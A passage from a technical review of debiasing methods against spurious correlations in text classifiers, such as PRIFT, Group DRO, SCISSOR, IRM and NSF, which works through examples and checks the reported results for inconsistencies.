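| Shakespeare 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

No threshold on this value separates the two styles before the projection, but a threshold of 0.175 does afterwards. In the earlier example with one coordinate for sentiment and one for style, PRIFT would change nothing, because every formal review already has the same style value.

Gao and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They plotted the debiased Yelp embeddings with t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and saw the reviews grouped mainly by sentiment. They add that style-specific subclusters may persist and that PRIFT does not completely erase style, because it preserves information in directions perpendicular to the prompt. But the style also survives along the prompt's own direction, because the means stay apart.

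However, the paper describes the subtraction inconsistently. The step-by-step algorithm corrects a review only along the vector of its own style, as described here, while an equation in the main text sums over all styles. Summing could remove much more of the difference between styles, so anyone reimplementing PRIFT should check which version produced the results.

If the style is still there, the projection must help in some other way, possibly by reducing noise. Suppose a head gives positive reviews an average score of 3 in the usual style and 1 in the rare style, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. It misclassifies those that score below zero, which is 0.1% of reviews in the usual style and 15.9% in the rare style. If the projection lowers the standard deviation to 0.8 without moving the averages, the error in the rare style falls to 10.6%, even though the usual style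 keeps its two-point advantage.

This works only if the variation along the prompt vector is noise. Step 4 averages positive and negative reviews together, so if positive Hemingway reviews lie further along the vector than negative ones, PRIFT also deletes that difference and loses some information about sentiment.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, target the style's advantage directly. They compute the average difference between the mean embeddings of two styles with the same label, then penalise the classifier when its weights align with that difference and reward it when they align with the difference between labels within one style. This addresses what PRIFT leaves in place, but it requires a style label for every training text and also trains the encoder.

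It is also uncertain how well a prompt vector isolates a style. According to Hugging Face's *e5 small v2*, the documentation for a smaller E5 encoder, cosine similarities between texts mostly lie between 0.7 and 1.0. The values 0.30 and 0.10 above are therefore only illustrative, and two style prompts probably have similar vectors. If their similarity is 0.8, only 10% of the Hemingway vector's squared length lies along the direction that separates it from the Shakespeare vector, and the other 90% lies along the direction they share. Most of the variation that PRIFT removes may therefore have little to do with the difference between Hemingway and Shakespeare.

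### Group DRO: more weight for the worst group

Since the projection leaves the style in place, PRIFT relies on its last step to discourage the head from using it. Group DRO stands for group distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ),

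where θ stands for the classifier's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical way to train large networks with this goal. Their algorithm keeps a weight q for each group and alternates between two updates. First it multiplies the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1. Then it adjusts the classifier, with each example counting in proportion to the weight of its group.

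In the invented set of 1,000 reviews, the four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each. Suppose the two common groups have a loss of 0.1, the two rare ones have a loss of 0.9, and η is 1. After one round for all four groups, the common groups have weights of 0.155 each and the rare ones 0.345. Standard training in effect gives each rare group a weight of 0.05, its share of the data. The weights keep shifting until the losses are equal, so if the head relies on style, the reviews that contradict it have a growing influence on training.

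Group DRO works less well when a large network fits every training example, because no group then has a high training loss for it to correct. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words often appear in pairs labelled as contradictions. When they trained BERT until it fitted the training data almost perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% with standard training and 66.4% with Group DRO. When they stopped training early, it was 66.0% with standard training and 77.7% with Group DRO.

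A simpler scheme that gives every group the same total weight throughout training came within six points of Group DRO on two image datasets. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below standard training, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group.

Group DRO needs the group of every training example. PRIFT takes each review's label from the data and its style from the nearest prompt, so some reviews may end up in the wrong group. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO can work with imperfect groups.

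### Worst-group accuracy on Yelp, beer reviews and CivilComments

The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Gao and colleagues report. Zhou and Zhu's CCR retrains the final layer. It had the best earlier results on these datasets among methods that don't use style or identity labels. Two of the PRIFT versions assign the style or identity value with a probe trained on labelled examples instead of using the nearest prompt.

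| Method | Attribute labels | Yelp-Author-Style | Beer | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 85.00% | 90.00% | 57.40% |
| CCR | none | 88.74% | 93.04% | 70.67% |
| PRIFT, nearest prompt | none | 91.15% | 93.00% | 74.12% |
| PRIFT, probe | 10% of texts | 91.00% | not reported | 70.37% |
| PRIFT, probe | all texts | 92.10% | not reported | 77.66% |
| PRIFT, true attribute | all texts | 92.40% | not reported | 78.19% |

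The Yelp result looks solid. PRIFT beats standard training by 6.15 points, or about 14 reviews in a worst group of roughly 235. The margin of error for a group that size is just under four points. Gao and colleagues averaged five runs, but all five used the same test reviews, so averaging does not reduce this margin.

Using true style labels adds only 1.25 points, a difference of three reviews, so prompts are evidently good enough for distinguishing these two exaggerated styles. On the beer reviews, PRIFT and CCR are effectively tied.

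On CivilComments, the version with 10% of the identity labels does more than seven points worse than the version with all of them. This is puzzling because 10% of this dataset is about 27,000 comments, which should be plenty for training a probe on 768 coordinates. On Yelp, where 10% is only 181 reviews, the drop was 1.1 points.

### Four figures for CivilComments

The paper's abstract says that PRIFT improves worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by over 20 points compared with standard training. The main results table shows a gain of 16.7 points. Other parts of the paper give other figures:

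| Where the figure appears | Worst-group accuracy | Gain over 57.40% |
|---|---|---|
| Main table, ablation and comparison of label sources | 74.12% | 16.7 points |
| Running text | 78.12% | 20.7 points |
| Version with true identity labels | 78.19% | 20.8 points |
| Table on prompts written by language models | 88.12% | 30.7 points |

In the tables, the gain exceeds 20 points only with a full set of identity labels or in the last row, which contradicts the others. The paper reports worst-group accuracies of 74.12%, 78.12% and 88.12%, all supposedly for the version without labels. It pairs each with the same overall accuracy, 91.29%, and reports a gap consistent with the two numbers. The 74.12% figure is the most plausible, since it appears in several tables and is lower than the result with true labels.

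A second problem is that the two accuracies may cover different groups. The 57.40% comes from *Just Train Twice* by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), who took the lowest accuracy among 16 overlapping groups, the toxic and the harmless comments for each of eight identities. Gao and colleagues list four groups, which merge all the identities into one. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) note in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that both versions are in use. Merging can hide low accuracy on one identity. If a classifier is right on 55% of the harmless comments that mention one identity and on 75% of those that mention another, equally common one, the merged group scores 65%. If PRIFT's 74.12% refers to the four merged groups, comparing it with 57.40% probably overstates how well PRIFT does.

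The remaining errors on CivilComments may also have little to do with identity. The equal opportunity gap is the largest difference between groups in the share of positive examples that the classifier recognises, and Gao and colleagues report an average gap of 0.0062 across their four datasets. Since no gap can be negative, the gap on any one dataset is at most 0.025. If the figure is right, PRIFT recognises toxic comments about equally well whether or not they mention an identity, and its low worst-group accuracy comes mostly from missing many toxic comments of both kinds. That would fit Liu and colleagues' remark that simply balancing toxic and harmless comments in training matches Group DRO on CivilComments.

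### Baselines from a different encoder

PRIFT runs on E5, but most of the methods in its comparison ran on BERT. For standard training, CCR and two other methods, JTT and AFR, Gao and colleagues report the same accuracies as Zhou and Zhu, to the second decimal place, on all four datasets. Those accuracies come from BERT, and new runs with another encoder, averaged over five seeds, would not reproduce them.

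Zhou and Zhu took their CivilComments and MultiNLI results for standard training, JTT and AFR from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023). Qiu and colleagues had taken the standard training and JTT results from Liu and colleagues, so the 57.40% baseline dates from 2021.

A probable typing error also appears in two of the papers. Gao and colleagues, like Zhou and Zhu, list 148,486 harmless training comments without an identity term. Qiu and colleagues and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) both give 148,186, which is also consistent with the total for harmless comments in the latter. The difference is negligible, but the shared error is further evidence of copying.

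Because the main comparison reuses published results, it changes the encoder along with the debiasing method, and also replaces a fine-tuned encoder with a frozen one. A better encoder could explain part of PRIFT's advantage, but the change of encoder could also make that advantage look smaller. For Yelp, the ablation gives a baseline of 81.23% for standard training instead of 85.00%, presumably from an actual run with E5. If so, PRIFT's gain on Yelp with the encoder held fixed is 9.9 points, more than the main table suggests.

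The main comparison includes one baseline that does use E5, a classifier that uses the prompts but not the projection. Its worst-group accuracy was 83.33% on Yelp, 88.50% on the beer reviews and 55.60% on CivilComments. But on both CivilComments and MultiNLI, its overall accuracy is exactly 0.9 points below BERT's and its worst-group accuracy exactly 1.8 points below. Identical gaps are an odd coincidence for two different encoders on two unrelated tasks, so this row may not be reliable either.

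### Projection and reweighting, separately and together

The ablation, a test of the method with parts switched off, gives these worst-group accuracies:

| Version | Yelp-Author-Style | Beer | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.23% | 90.00% | 57.40% | 67.90% |
| Projection only | 87.80% | 82.13% | 65.76% | 73.77% |
| Group DRO only | 85.55% | 70.03% | 63.42% | 71.42% |
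| Both | 91.15% | 93.00% | 74.12% | 79.63% |

On Yelp, the projection alone raises worst-group accuracy by 6.6 points and Group DRO alone raises it by 4.3. On the beer reviews, they lower it by 8 and 20 points respectively, and only the combination helps. Gao and colleagues explain that the projection removes distracting variation, so that Group DRO can then find the reviews that matter. The full method gains 9.9 points on Yelp, less than the 10.9-point sum of the separate gains, although Gao and colleagues write that the joint gain exceeds the sum.

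Except on Yelp, the first row of the table again contains the BERT results. This matters most for the beer reviews, where the drop from 90.00% to 82.13% compares BERT without the projection to E5 with it. We therefore can't tell from the ablation whether the projection helped or hurt E5. A plain E5 head might have scored 80% on the worst group, in which case the projection helped a little, or 90%, in which case it did real damage. The last three rows can be compared with each other, since they presumably all come from E5. On every dataset, the full method beats either part alone by at least three points.

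Group DRO is designed to raise worst-group accuracy, so its low score on the beer reviews needs explaining. Overfitting is a likely candidate. The smallest training group has only 65 reviews, and the whole training set has 1,235. A linear head with 768 weights can usually fit even random labels on a set of that size, so extra weight on 65 reviews may make it fit their peculiarities. On larger datasets, LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose and then collapsed when they gave more weight to the rarer label during long training runs. They suspect that the model had overfitted the smallest group. It is unclear why the projection would prevent this on the beer reviews. It could leave the head less to memorise by removing some of the variation within each group, but it removes only one direction out of 768.

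### How much the wording matters

Gao and colleagues tried four kinds of style prompt on the Yelp and beer reviews:

- a full sentence, "The following is a review written in [style] style."
- only the name, such as "Hemingway"
- a description without the name, such as "Short, direct, and concise sentences"
- the phrase "A text written in the style of [style]."

The last option did best, while the name and the description gave nearly identical results, so a developer can describe a style without knowing whose it is. For the label prompts, a short phrase ("a Yelp review expressing negative") did better than a longer sentence or the bare label. If the team compared the wordings on the test reviews, picking the best one would make the final scores slightly too high. But they used the same training settings for all four datasets, whereas the settings for JTT and AFR are tuned on validation data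 with group labels.

The wording of the prompt makes little difference, which is convenient for users but has two possible explanations. The encoder may map "Hemingway" and "short, direct sentences" to similar vectors because they describe the same style. Or E5 may give most prompts similar vectors, whatever they describe. A prompt about something irrelevant, such as the weather, would be a good control. If it worked as well as the Hemingway prompt, the result would not depend on describing the style.

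In another test, the team swapped the two label prompts, so that the weights for positive reviews started from the "negative" prompt and vice versa. Worst-group accuracy fell from 91.15% to 13.33% on Yelp and from 93.00% to 19.91% on the beer reviews. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the head uses the meaning of the prompts. The size of the drop is strange, though, because the prompts only provide the starting weights, and 25 passes through correctly labelled data should normally correct a bad start. Overall accuracy on Yelp was 34.25%, well below chance for two labels, so training seems to have changed the head little. If that is also true with the correct prompts, PRIFT's head is closer to a fixed prompt-based classifier than to a trained one, and its resistance to shortcuts may come partly from learning so little from the biased data.

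Finally, the team had language models read the training texts and write the style prompts themselves. On Yelp, this gave the following worst-group accuracies:

| Author of the style prompts | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| The researchers | 91.15% |
| GPT-4o | 89.98% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.17% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 88.34% |

The gap between GPT-4o and the researchers is about three reviews, and GPT-4o is now an old model. *PRISM* (2025) uses a similar approach for models that match images with text. A language model describes misleading cues, such as the desert behind a camel, and those descriptions guide the projection. Automatic prompts could remove PRIFT's main practical limitation, the need to know the spurious attribute in advance. But the styles in Yelp-Author-Style are so exaggerated that a language model can easily detect them. The matching test on CivilComments, where the cue is subtler,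 produced the implausible 88.12%. In that table, even Flan-T5-XL's prompts reach 86.11%, about eight points more than PRIFT achieves elsewhere with the true identity labels.

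## Breaking up clusters of similar texts that share a label

Unlike PRIFT, the SCISSOR debiasing module by Yang and colleagues does not need a developer or language model to name the misleading style. It finds clusters in the embedding space where most texts share a label and trains a small network to break them up, because a classifier head could learn to recognize the clusters instead of the sentiment. On the team's own shifted test, SCISSOR raises the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa by 8 to 12 points, but most of that gain also appears when the training ignores the clusters and uses only the labels.

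### When the region decides the label

Yang and colleagues support their idea with two lemmas. The first one states that a smooth classifier gives similar outputs for similar embeddings. If two embeddings are less than α apart, the outputs differ by at most

√u · α · ‖∇f‖ + ½Mα,

where u is the number of coordinates, ‖∇f‖ is how fast the output changes with distance, and M limits how quickly that rate itself can change.

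The second lemma applies this to a small region in which one label is much more common than the other. It makes three claims: standard training will tend to predict the majority label for most of the region, the expected error rate on the minority texts stays above some positive number, and this number rises during training. The proof compares a majority text d with a minority text d′, both within α of the region's centre c. If P is the probability that the classifier gives to the majority label, then

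P(d′) > P(d) − 2√u · α · ‖∇f(c)‖ − Mα.

Suppose the classifier gives a positive food review a 95% probability of being positive, and the two subtracted terms add up to 0.2. A negative food review in the same region then gets at least a 75% probability of being positive, so the classifier mislabels it.

The argument works only if the output changes slowly across the cluster. Suppose positive and negative food reviews lie 0.05 on either side of the centre along a sentiment direction. A linear head with a weight of 60 along that direction gives them scores of 3 and −3, or probabilities of 95% and 5%. It labels every review correctly, even if 95 out of 100 are positive. The output changes at a rate of 60/4 = 15 at the centre, so the subtracted terms exceed 1 and the lower bound is negative, which makes it uninformative. The factor √u, about 28 for BERT, weakens the bound further, and an ordinary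 Taylor expansion doesn't need it.

The claim that training raises the bound can also fail. When a linear head can separate the labels perfectly, its weights keep growing during training unless a penalty limits them. The output then changes faster at the boundary, which can lower the bound.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that larger models make fewer shortcut errors, but a larger u or M lowers only the bound, which is the guaranteed minimum error. If that minimum falls from 30% to 10%, the actual error can still be 40%. The lemmas describe a real risk for heads that change slowly, but experiments are needed to measure it.

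### Markov clustering on four reviews

SCISSOR finds its regions with Markov clustering, which the team also used to make its biased and balanced splits. To illustrate the clustering, suppose there are two reviews about food and two about service. Each review has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.8 to the other review on the same subject, and 0.2 to each review on the other subject.

Dividing by the total of 2.2 turns these similarities into probabilities for a random walk. From the first food review, the walk stays put 45.5% of the time, moves to the other food review 36.4% of the time, and moves to each service review 9.1% of the time. Squaring the matrix gives the probabilities after two steps, which are 35.5% for the first food review, 34.7% for the other, and 14.9% for each service review. The probabilities are now more even, which makes the groups less distinct.

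The next step, inflation, sharpens them again by raising every probability to a power and rescaling. With a power of 2, the three numbers become 43.4%, 41.4% and 7.6%. The algorithm then repeats both steps. The table shows the total probability of moving from a food review to either service review:

| Rounds completed | Power of 2 | Power of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 15.2% | 21.6% |
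| 2 | 10.8% | 26.8% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 34.2% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 48.3% |

With a power of 2, the links between the subjects disappear and leave two clusters. With a power of 1.5, the probability approaches 50%, so all four reviews form one cluster. The clusters therefore depend on the power, which Yang and colleagues do not state.

The matrix has one entry for every pair of texts, which would be about 196 billion for the full set of Yelp training sentences. The team suggests keeping only the entries for each text's nearest neighbours, so that most of the matrix is zero.

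### Four triplets for each text

After clustering, SCISSOR picks an anchor text from a skewed cluster and draws three other texts at random. A "positive" sample here is one that should move closer to the anchor, whatever its sentiment.

| Role | Label | Cluster | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | positive | food | "great pizza" |
| Positive sample | same as the anchor | different | "such a kind waiter" |
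| Intermediate sample | same as the anchor | same | "delicious pasta" |
| Negative sample | different | any | "the room was filthy" |

These four texts form four triplets, each with a reference text, one text to pull closer and one to push away:

| Reference | Pull closer | Push away |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Positive | Negative |
| Anchor | Intermediate | Negative |
| Intermediate | Positive | Negative |
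| Anchor | Positive | Intermediate |

The triplet loss for a reference a, a text p to pull closer and a text n to push away is

max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + 0.2),

where D is the cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine similarity. If p is at a distance of 0.3 and n at 0.4, the loss is 0.1. Once n is at least 0.2 further away than p, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training.

The first three triplets separate the labels, and only the last one works against the clusters. It requires "great pizza" to be closer to praise for a waiter than to praise for pasta. In large clusters, this can't hold for every text. If all vectors have length 1, the cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance. For two equally large clusters with the same label, the average cosine distance between the clusters therefore exceeds the average within them by half the squared Euclidean distance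 between their means. This difference is never negative, so the loss from the last triplet averages at least 0.2, and it reaches that minimum only when the two means coincide.

The last triplet therefore pushes praise for food and praise for service towards the same mean. TC-LEACE does something similar, using a formula to equalise the means of an attribute's classes within each task class. This is a better reason than the lemmas to expect SCISSOR to weaken a shortcut, at least for a linear head.

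The choice of negative samples is less convincing. The most useful negative sample for breaking the food shortcut would be a food complaint from the mostly positive cluster. If only 5 of 1,000 negative reviews lie in that cluster, a random draw will pick one of them 0.5% of the time.

### The Hopkins statistic as a stopping rule

The debiasing module is a single Transformer block, the type of layer used in encoders like BERT, placed on top of the frozen encoder. Training the module moves the texts' embeddings and can create new skewed clusters, so SCISSOR alternates between clustering and training until the Hopkins statistic, a measure of clustering, settles near 0.5. It then freezes the module and trains a linear head in the usual way. However, an appendix to the paper describes clustering as a one-time step before training, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose which version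 to follow.

The Hopkins statistic compares two kinds of distance. For a random sample of texts, one measures the distance w from each to its nearest neighbour. One also places the same number of random points in the space and measures the distance u from each to the nearest text. In the version that SCISSOR appears to use, the statistic is

H = Σ wᵏ / (Σ wᵏ + Σ uᵏ),

where k is usually the number of dimensions. If the texts are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and H is near 0.5. If they form tight groups, w is small and H approaches 0. Many authors put u in the numerator instead, so that clustered data approach 1. Wright (2022), in *Will the Real Hopkins Statistic Please Stand Up?*, notes persistent confusion about how to define and calculate the statistic.

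Before debiasing, Yang and colleagues measured an H of 0.000000016 for BERT on GYAFC and 0.000000017 on Yelp, which they interpret as strong clustering. But if k is 768, the number of coordinates in BERT's embeddings, H would be this low even if every w were just 2.3% smaller than every u. Wright warns in *A protocol for Hopkins statistic* (2022) that correlated data violate the test's assumption of uniform scatter. The coordinates of an embedding are correlated, so an elongated cloud of texts with no separate groups could also score near zero.

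The team reports that the statistic rises with model size. This holds on Yelp, where Llama 3.2 scored 0.0003, but not on GYAFC, where it scored 0, the lowest possible value.

A value of 0.5 is also an odd goal for a classifier, because three of the four triplets push the labels apart. A successful module should therefore produce at least two distinct groups, one for each label. The stopping rule makes more sense if the statistic covers the texts of one label at a time.

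### The rival methods

Yang and colleagues compared SCISSOR on text with two other methods, RAZOR and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. IRM divides the training data into environments, such as reviews from different websites, and looks for a representation for which the same head is best in all of them. Suppose formality agrees with sentiment in 90% of reviews on one website and 60% on another. A head that uses only formality does best with scores of ±2.2 on the first site and ±0.4 on the second. No single weight is best for both sites, so IRM discourages the use of formality. A feature that tracks sentiment equally well on both sites has the same best weight on both.

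In practice, IRM adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty is large if multiplying all the scores by a slightly different factor would lower the loss in some environment. IRM relies on the correlation varying between environments, but Yang and colleagues do not explain how they divided their data into environments. If they divided it randomly, the correlation would be about the same in each environment, and IRM would have little variation to detect.

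*RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) rewrites the training texts instead. It describes each text by its distinctive words and their positions, then finds the texts that differ most from those with other labels. GPT-3.5 writes several versions of each of these texts, keeping the meaning relevant to the label, and a second query checks that the label still fits. RAZOR keeps the version that differs least from texts with other labels, then repeats the process.

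RAZOR was tested on fact-checking data, where words like "not" are correlated with false claims. In a sample of 500 claims, rewriting cut these negations by 36%. On a test without this correlation, BERT's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 66.7%, with a reported spread of about two points. RAZOR targets surface wording, so it is less useful when the test depends on clusters of embeddings.

### Accuracy on the balanced clusters

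In the main comparison, the classifiers were trained on skewed clusters and tested on balanced ones. The table also includes two variants from the ablation, one that builds triplets from labels alone and one that replaces Markov clustering with k-means. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Encoder and data | No debiasing | RAZOR | IRM | Label triplets | SCISSOR, k-means | SCISSOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
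| BERT, GYAFC | 70.40 | 72.76 | 77.82 | 77.60 | 76.52 | 78.20 |
| BERT, Yelp | 81.17 | 82.20 | 87.29 | 88.60 | 88.50 | 90.65 |
| RoBERTa, GYAFC | 73.66 | 73.58 | 79.61 | 81.32 | 81.30 | 81.34 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 75.76 | 76.36 | 84.53 | 87.70 | 87.78 | 87.79 |
| Llama 3.2, GYAFC | 89.40 | 87.00 | 83.65 | 89.40 | 89.42 | 89.46 |
| Llama 3.2, Yelp | 95.00 | 94.44 | 94.87 | 94.64 | 94.90 | 95.20 |

SCISSOR has the highest accuracy in every row. For BERT and RoBERTa, the gains over no debiasing range from 7.7 to 12.0 points. For Llama, the gains are effectively zero (0.06 and 0.20 points).

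The paper's abstract hides this difference. In it, Yang and colleagues report F1 gains of 5.3 points on GYAFC and 7.3 points on Yelp. These are averages over the three encoders:

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | Llama 3.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GYAFC | +8 | +8 | 0 | +5.3 |
| Yelp | +10 | +12 | 0 | +7.3 |

The benefit was larger than the averages for the two older encoders and smaller for the newer one. The abstract also gives a gain of about 11.9% for BERT on text, which is a relative increase. In absolute terms, BERT's F1 rose by an average of 9 points.

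The abstract presents SCISSOR's gains as a comparison with several baselines, but the figures match the comparison with no debiasing. IRM is a stronger baseline, which SCISSOR beats by an average of 2.6 points of accuracy on GYAFC and 2.3 on Yelp. Most of the GYAFC lead comes from Llama, where IRM lowered accuracy by almost six points. With BERT on GYAFC, the two methods are 0.4 points apart.

The results tables contain no margins of error, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real. The first measurement of the drop between skewed and balanced clusters used test sets of 500 texts, which gives an accuracy of 80% a margin of about 3.5 points either way. The final comparison probably used more texts or averaged several runs, since its accuracies are not multiples of 0.2 points. Even so, differences of less than a point are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

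### How much the clusters contribute

The variant with label triplets is the most important comparison because it leaves out SCISSOR's new element, the use of clusters. It pulls texts with the same label together and pushes texts with different labels apart.

| Encoder and data | Gain from label triplets | Further gain from clusters |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, GYAFC | 7.20 | 0.60 |
| BERT, Yelp | 7.43 | 2.05 |
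| RoBERTa, GYAFC | 7.66 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 11.94 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2, GYAFC | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2, Yelp | −0.36 | 0.56 |

Label triplets account for at least 99% of the gain with RoBERTa. With BERT, they account for 92% on GYAFC and 78% on Yelp. Yang and colleagues write that SCISSOR consistently beats label triplets by about two points, but on text it does so in only one of six cases, and the average margin is 0.6 points. The average margin on their two image datasets is 1.6 points, so the clusters may matter more there.

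The k-means result makes the contribution look even smaller. With BERT, the k-means version does worse than label triplets, by 1.1 points on GYAFC and 0.1 on Yelp. Only the clusters from Markov clustering clearly help, and that method also defined the test.

The results are nearly tied because label triplets already pull together texts from different clusters, such as praise for food and praise for service, most of the time. In a dataset with 20 equally large clusters, a randomly chosen text with the same label as the anchor has about a 95% chance of coming from a different cluster. SCISSOR's anchor-positive-negative triplet raises that chance to 100%, and the other triplets add little.

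When the module detects that reviews are positive and groups them in a region of their own, it does what a sentiment classifier needs. The team thought that label triplets might create new skewed clusters by pulling texts with the same label together, but a cluster of positive reviews is harmful only if the module also puts complaints in it.

### A larger network than the baseline's

Label triplets may also help, regardless of shortcuts, because SCISSOR's module adds many trainable weights to the classifier. Its eight-head attention layer and feedforward layer, each 768 units wide, have about three million in total, compared with about 1,500 in the linear head that follows. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the classifiers without debiasing also had a trainable Transformer block.

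If the baselines had only a linear head on a frozen encoder, part of the improvement could come from the larger network. In Uddin and colleagues' comparison on ordinary tests, full fine-tuning beat a linear head on frozen RoBERTa-large by six points, which suggests how much extra trainable capacity can help. A fair control would train the same block on the same texts with the standard loss and no triplets. If this block also reached 88% with BERT on Yelp, neither the clusters nor the triplets would explain the gain.

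SCISSOR's accuracy on new texts from the skewed clusters is also missing. If it rose as much as accuracy on the balanced clusters, SCISSOR would be a better classifier in general, with no special resistance to shortcuts. If it stayed the same or fell slightly while accuracy on the balanced clusters rose, that would fit the idea that the module had removed a shortcut.

The team measured how far the label groups moved apart. The change was 0.40 for both BERT and RoBERTa on GYAFC, 0.26 and 0.19 on Yelp, and no more than 0.02 for Llama. The labels therefore separated more in the encoders whose accuracy improved. But a larger network trained on labels would probably separate them too.

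### Do the clusters correspond to topics?

SCISSOR's motivating example involves a cluster of food reviews, but the team's own comparison with a topic model, which infers topics from words that tend to occur together, showed almost no match between clusters and topics. The adjusted Rand index behind that comparison looks at pairs of texts:

ARI = (shared pairs − shared pairs expected by chance) / (maximum − shared pairs expected by chance).

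A shared pair is one that both groupings put together. On GYAFC, the reported values are 0.62 for BERT and 0.13 for RoBERTa. The Yelp values reach 2.44, above the maximum of 1, so the figures are most likely percentages. Other clustering studies also use percentages, such as *Breaking Structural Isolation* (2026), which lists adjusted Rand indices such as 22.10 and 56.10.

On that reading, the best agreement is 0.0244. With ten equally large clusters and ten equally large topics, two texts from the same cluster would share a topic 10% of the time by chance, 12.2% of the time at an index of 0.0244, and 10.6% of the time at BERT's 0.0062 on GYAFC. Knowing a text's cluster would therefore barely help predict its topic.

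The topic model could be part of the problem. It learns from words that appear together, and a nine-word Yelp sentence contains few of them. The clusters might match topics a person would recognise better than they match the model's topics, but the published figures don't show this.

Comparing word order as well as the words themselves gives a similarly weak pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity of two Yelp sentences is 27.3 when they are in the same BERT cluster and 24.8 when they are in different ones. For Llama, the figures are 25.0 and 25.1. SCISSOR may therefore be breaking up groups of similarly worded sentences more than groups with a shared subject.

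### Looking for the exceptions instead

No other team appears to have published a retest of SCISSOR since its publication at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Two other methods also work without a named attribute, but they look for texts that contradict the shortcut instead of trying to break up whole clusters. Neither method's study includes SCISSOR in its comparisons.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, call their method NSF, for neutralising spurious features. It has four steps:

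1. Train a classifier in the standard way and compute the mean embedding of each label.
2. Within each label, separate the texts that lie closer to the other label's mean from the rest. Treat the first group as the exceptions to the shortcut.
3. Average the means of the two groups with equal weight. This gives an estimate of what the label's mean would be without the spurious correlation. Then learn to rescale and shift each coordinate so that texts move towards this new mean.
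4. Retrain the head on the changed embeddings, with equal numbers of texts from the two groups.

The earlier example with one coordinate for sentiment and one for style shows when this works. Each coordinate is +1 or −1, and 90% of positive reviews are formal, while 90% of negative ones are informal. The mean positive review is therefore at (1, 0.8) and the mean negative one at (−1, −0.8). An informal positive review at (1, −1) has a squared distance of 3.24 from the positive mean and 4.04 from the negative mean. Because it is closer to the positive mean, NSF would not detect it as an exception.

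If style were slightly stronger, with values of ±1.2, the means would be at (1, 0.96) and (−1, −0.96). The informal positive review at (1, −1.2) would then be closer to the negative mean (squared distance 4.06) than to the positive mean (4.67). NSF would detect it, average the two groups to (1, 0), and suppress the style coordinate. Li and colleagues prove that the separation works in this kind of model if the spurious attribute is strong enough, and they acknowledge that the method may miss weaker ones.

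Their text experiments used BERT. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Measure | Standard training | NSF | Group DRO, with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.09 | 80.43 | 81.40 |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 68.11 | 73.12 | 77.70 |
| CivilComments | Average | 92.34 | 87.19 | 88.90 |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 57.06 | 79.51 | 69.90 |

Without group labels, NSF achieves about half of Group DRO's improvement on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, it beats Group DRO by almost ten points, which is surprising because it uses less information. Different group definitions could explain part of this, since some studies of CivilComments use four merged groups and others use 16 overlapping ones.

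NSF took at most 16 seconds to run on these two datasets once the embeddings were available. In a test on bird photographs, changing the embeddings raised worst-group accuracy from 72.60% to 87.85%. Keeping the original embeddings and retraining the head on a balanced sample raised it to 86.92%. Most of the gain therefore came from finding the exceptions, and changing the embeddings was not essential.

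Li and colleagues did not test NSF on Yelp or GYAFC, and review data would pose two problems. Rescaling single coordinates removes a style cleanly only if the style has its own coordinates, which is rare in real embeddings. Neutral and mislabelled sentences may also lie closer to the wrong label's mean, in which case NSF would treat them as exceptions and give them more weight, although they have little to do with a shortcut.

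The second method, from *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026), selects pairs of images that have different labels but very similar embeddings. Such a pair is likely to share a misleading attribute, like the background. The method learns a linear map that pushes these pairs apart and pulls together dissimilar images with the same label. SCISSOR's random draw usually misses these counterexamples.

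The team tested this on UrbanCars, a set of vehicle images in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the label. Among all pairs with different labels, 18.1% share at least one of these attributes, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs. With a linear head, accuracy on the worst group rose from 38.71% to 81.18%. The scores are consistent with a group of only 62 images, but the gain is far larger than the margin of error of about ten points.

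The comparison also avoids the doubt about network size, because the baseline used the same head and frozen encoder, and a linear map followed by a linear head is still a linear classifier. Methods in which a language model names the attribute did worse than no debiasing on these images, with 3% to 11% accuracy on the worst group. The second attribute came from pasting objects into the pictures, so a language model couldn't guess it from general knowledge.

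This approach may work less well on reviews. In the Yelp sentence data, two nearly identical neutral sentences can have opposite labels. The method would select them because they are so similar and try to push them apart, even though neither contains an opinion.

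## Training a network to discard topic information

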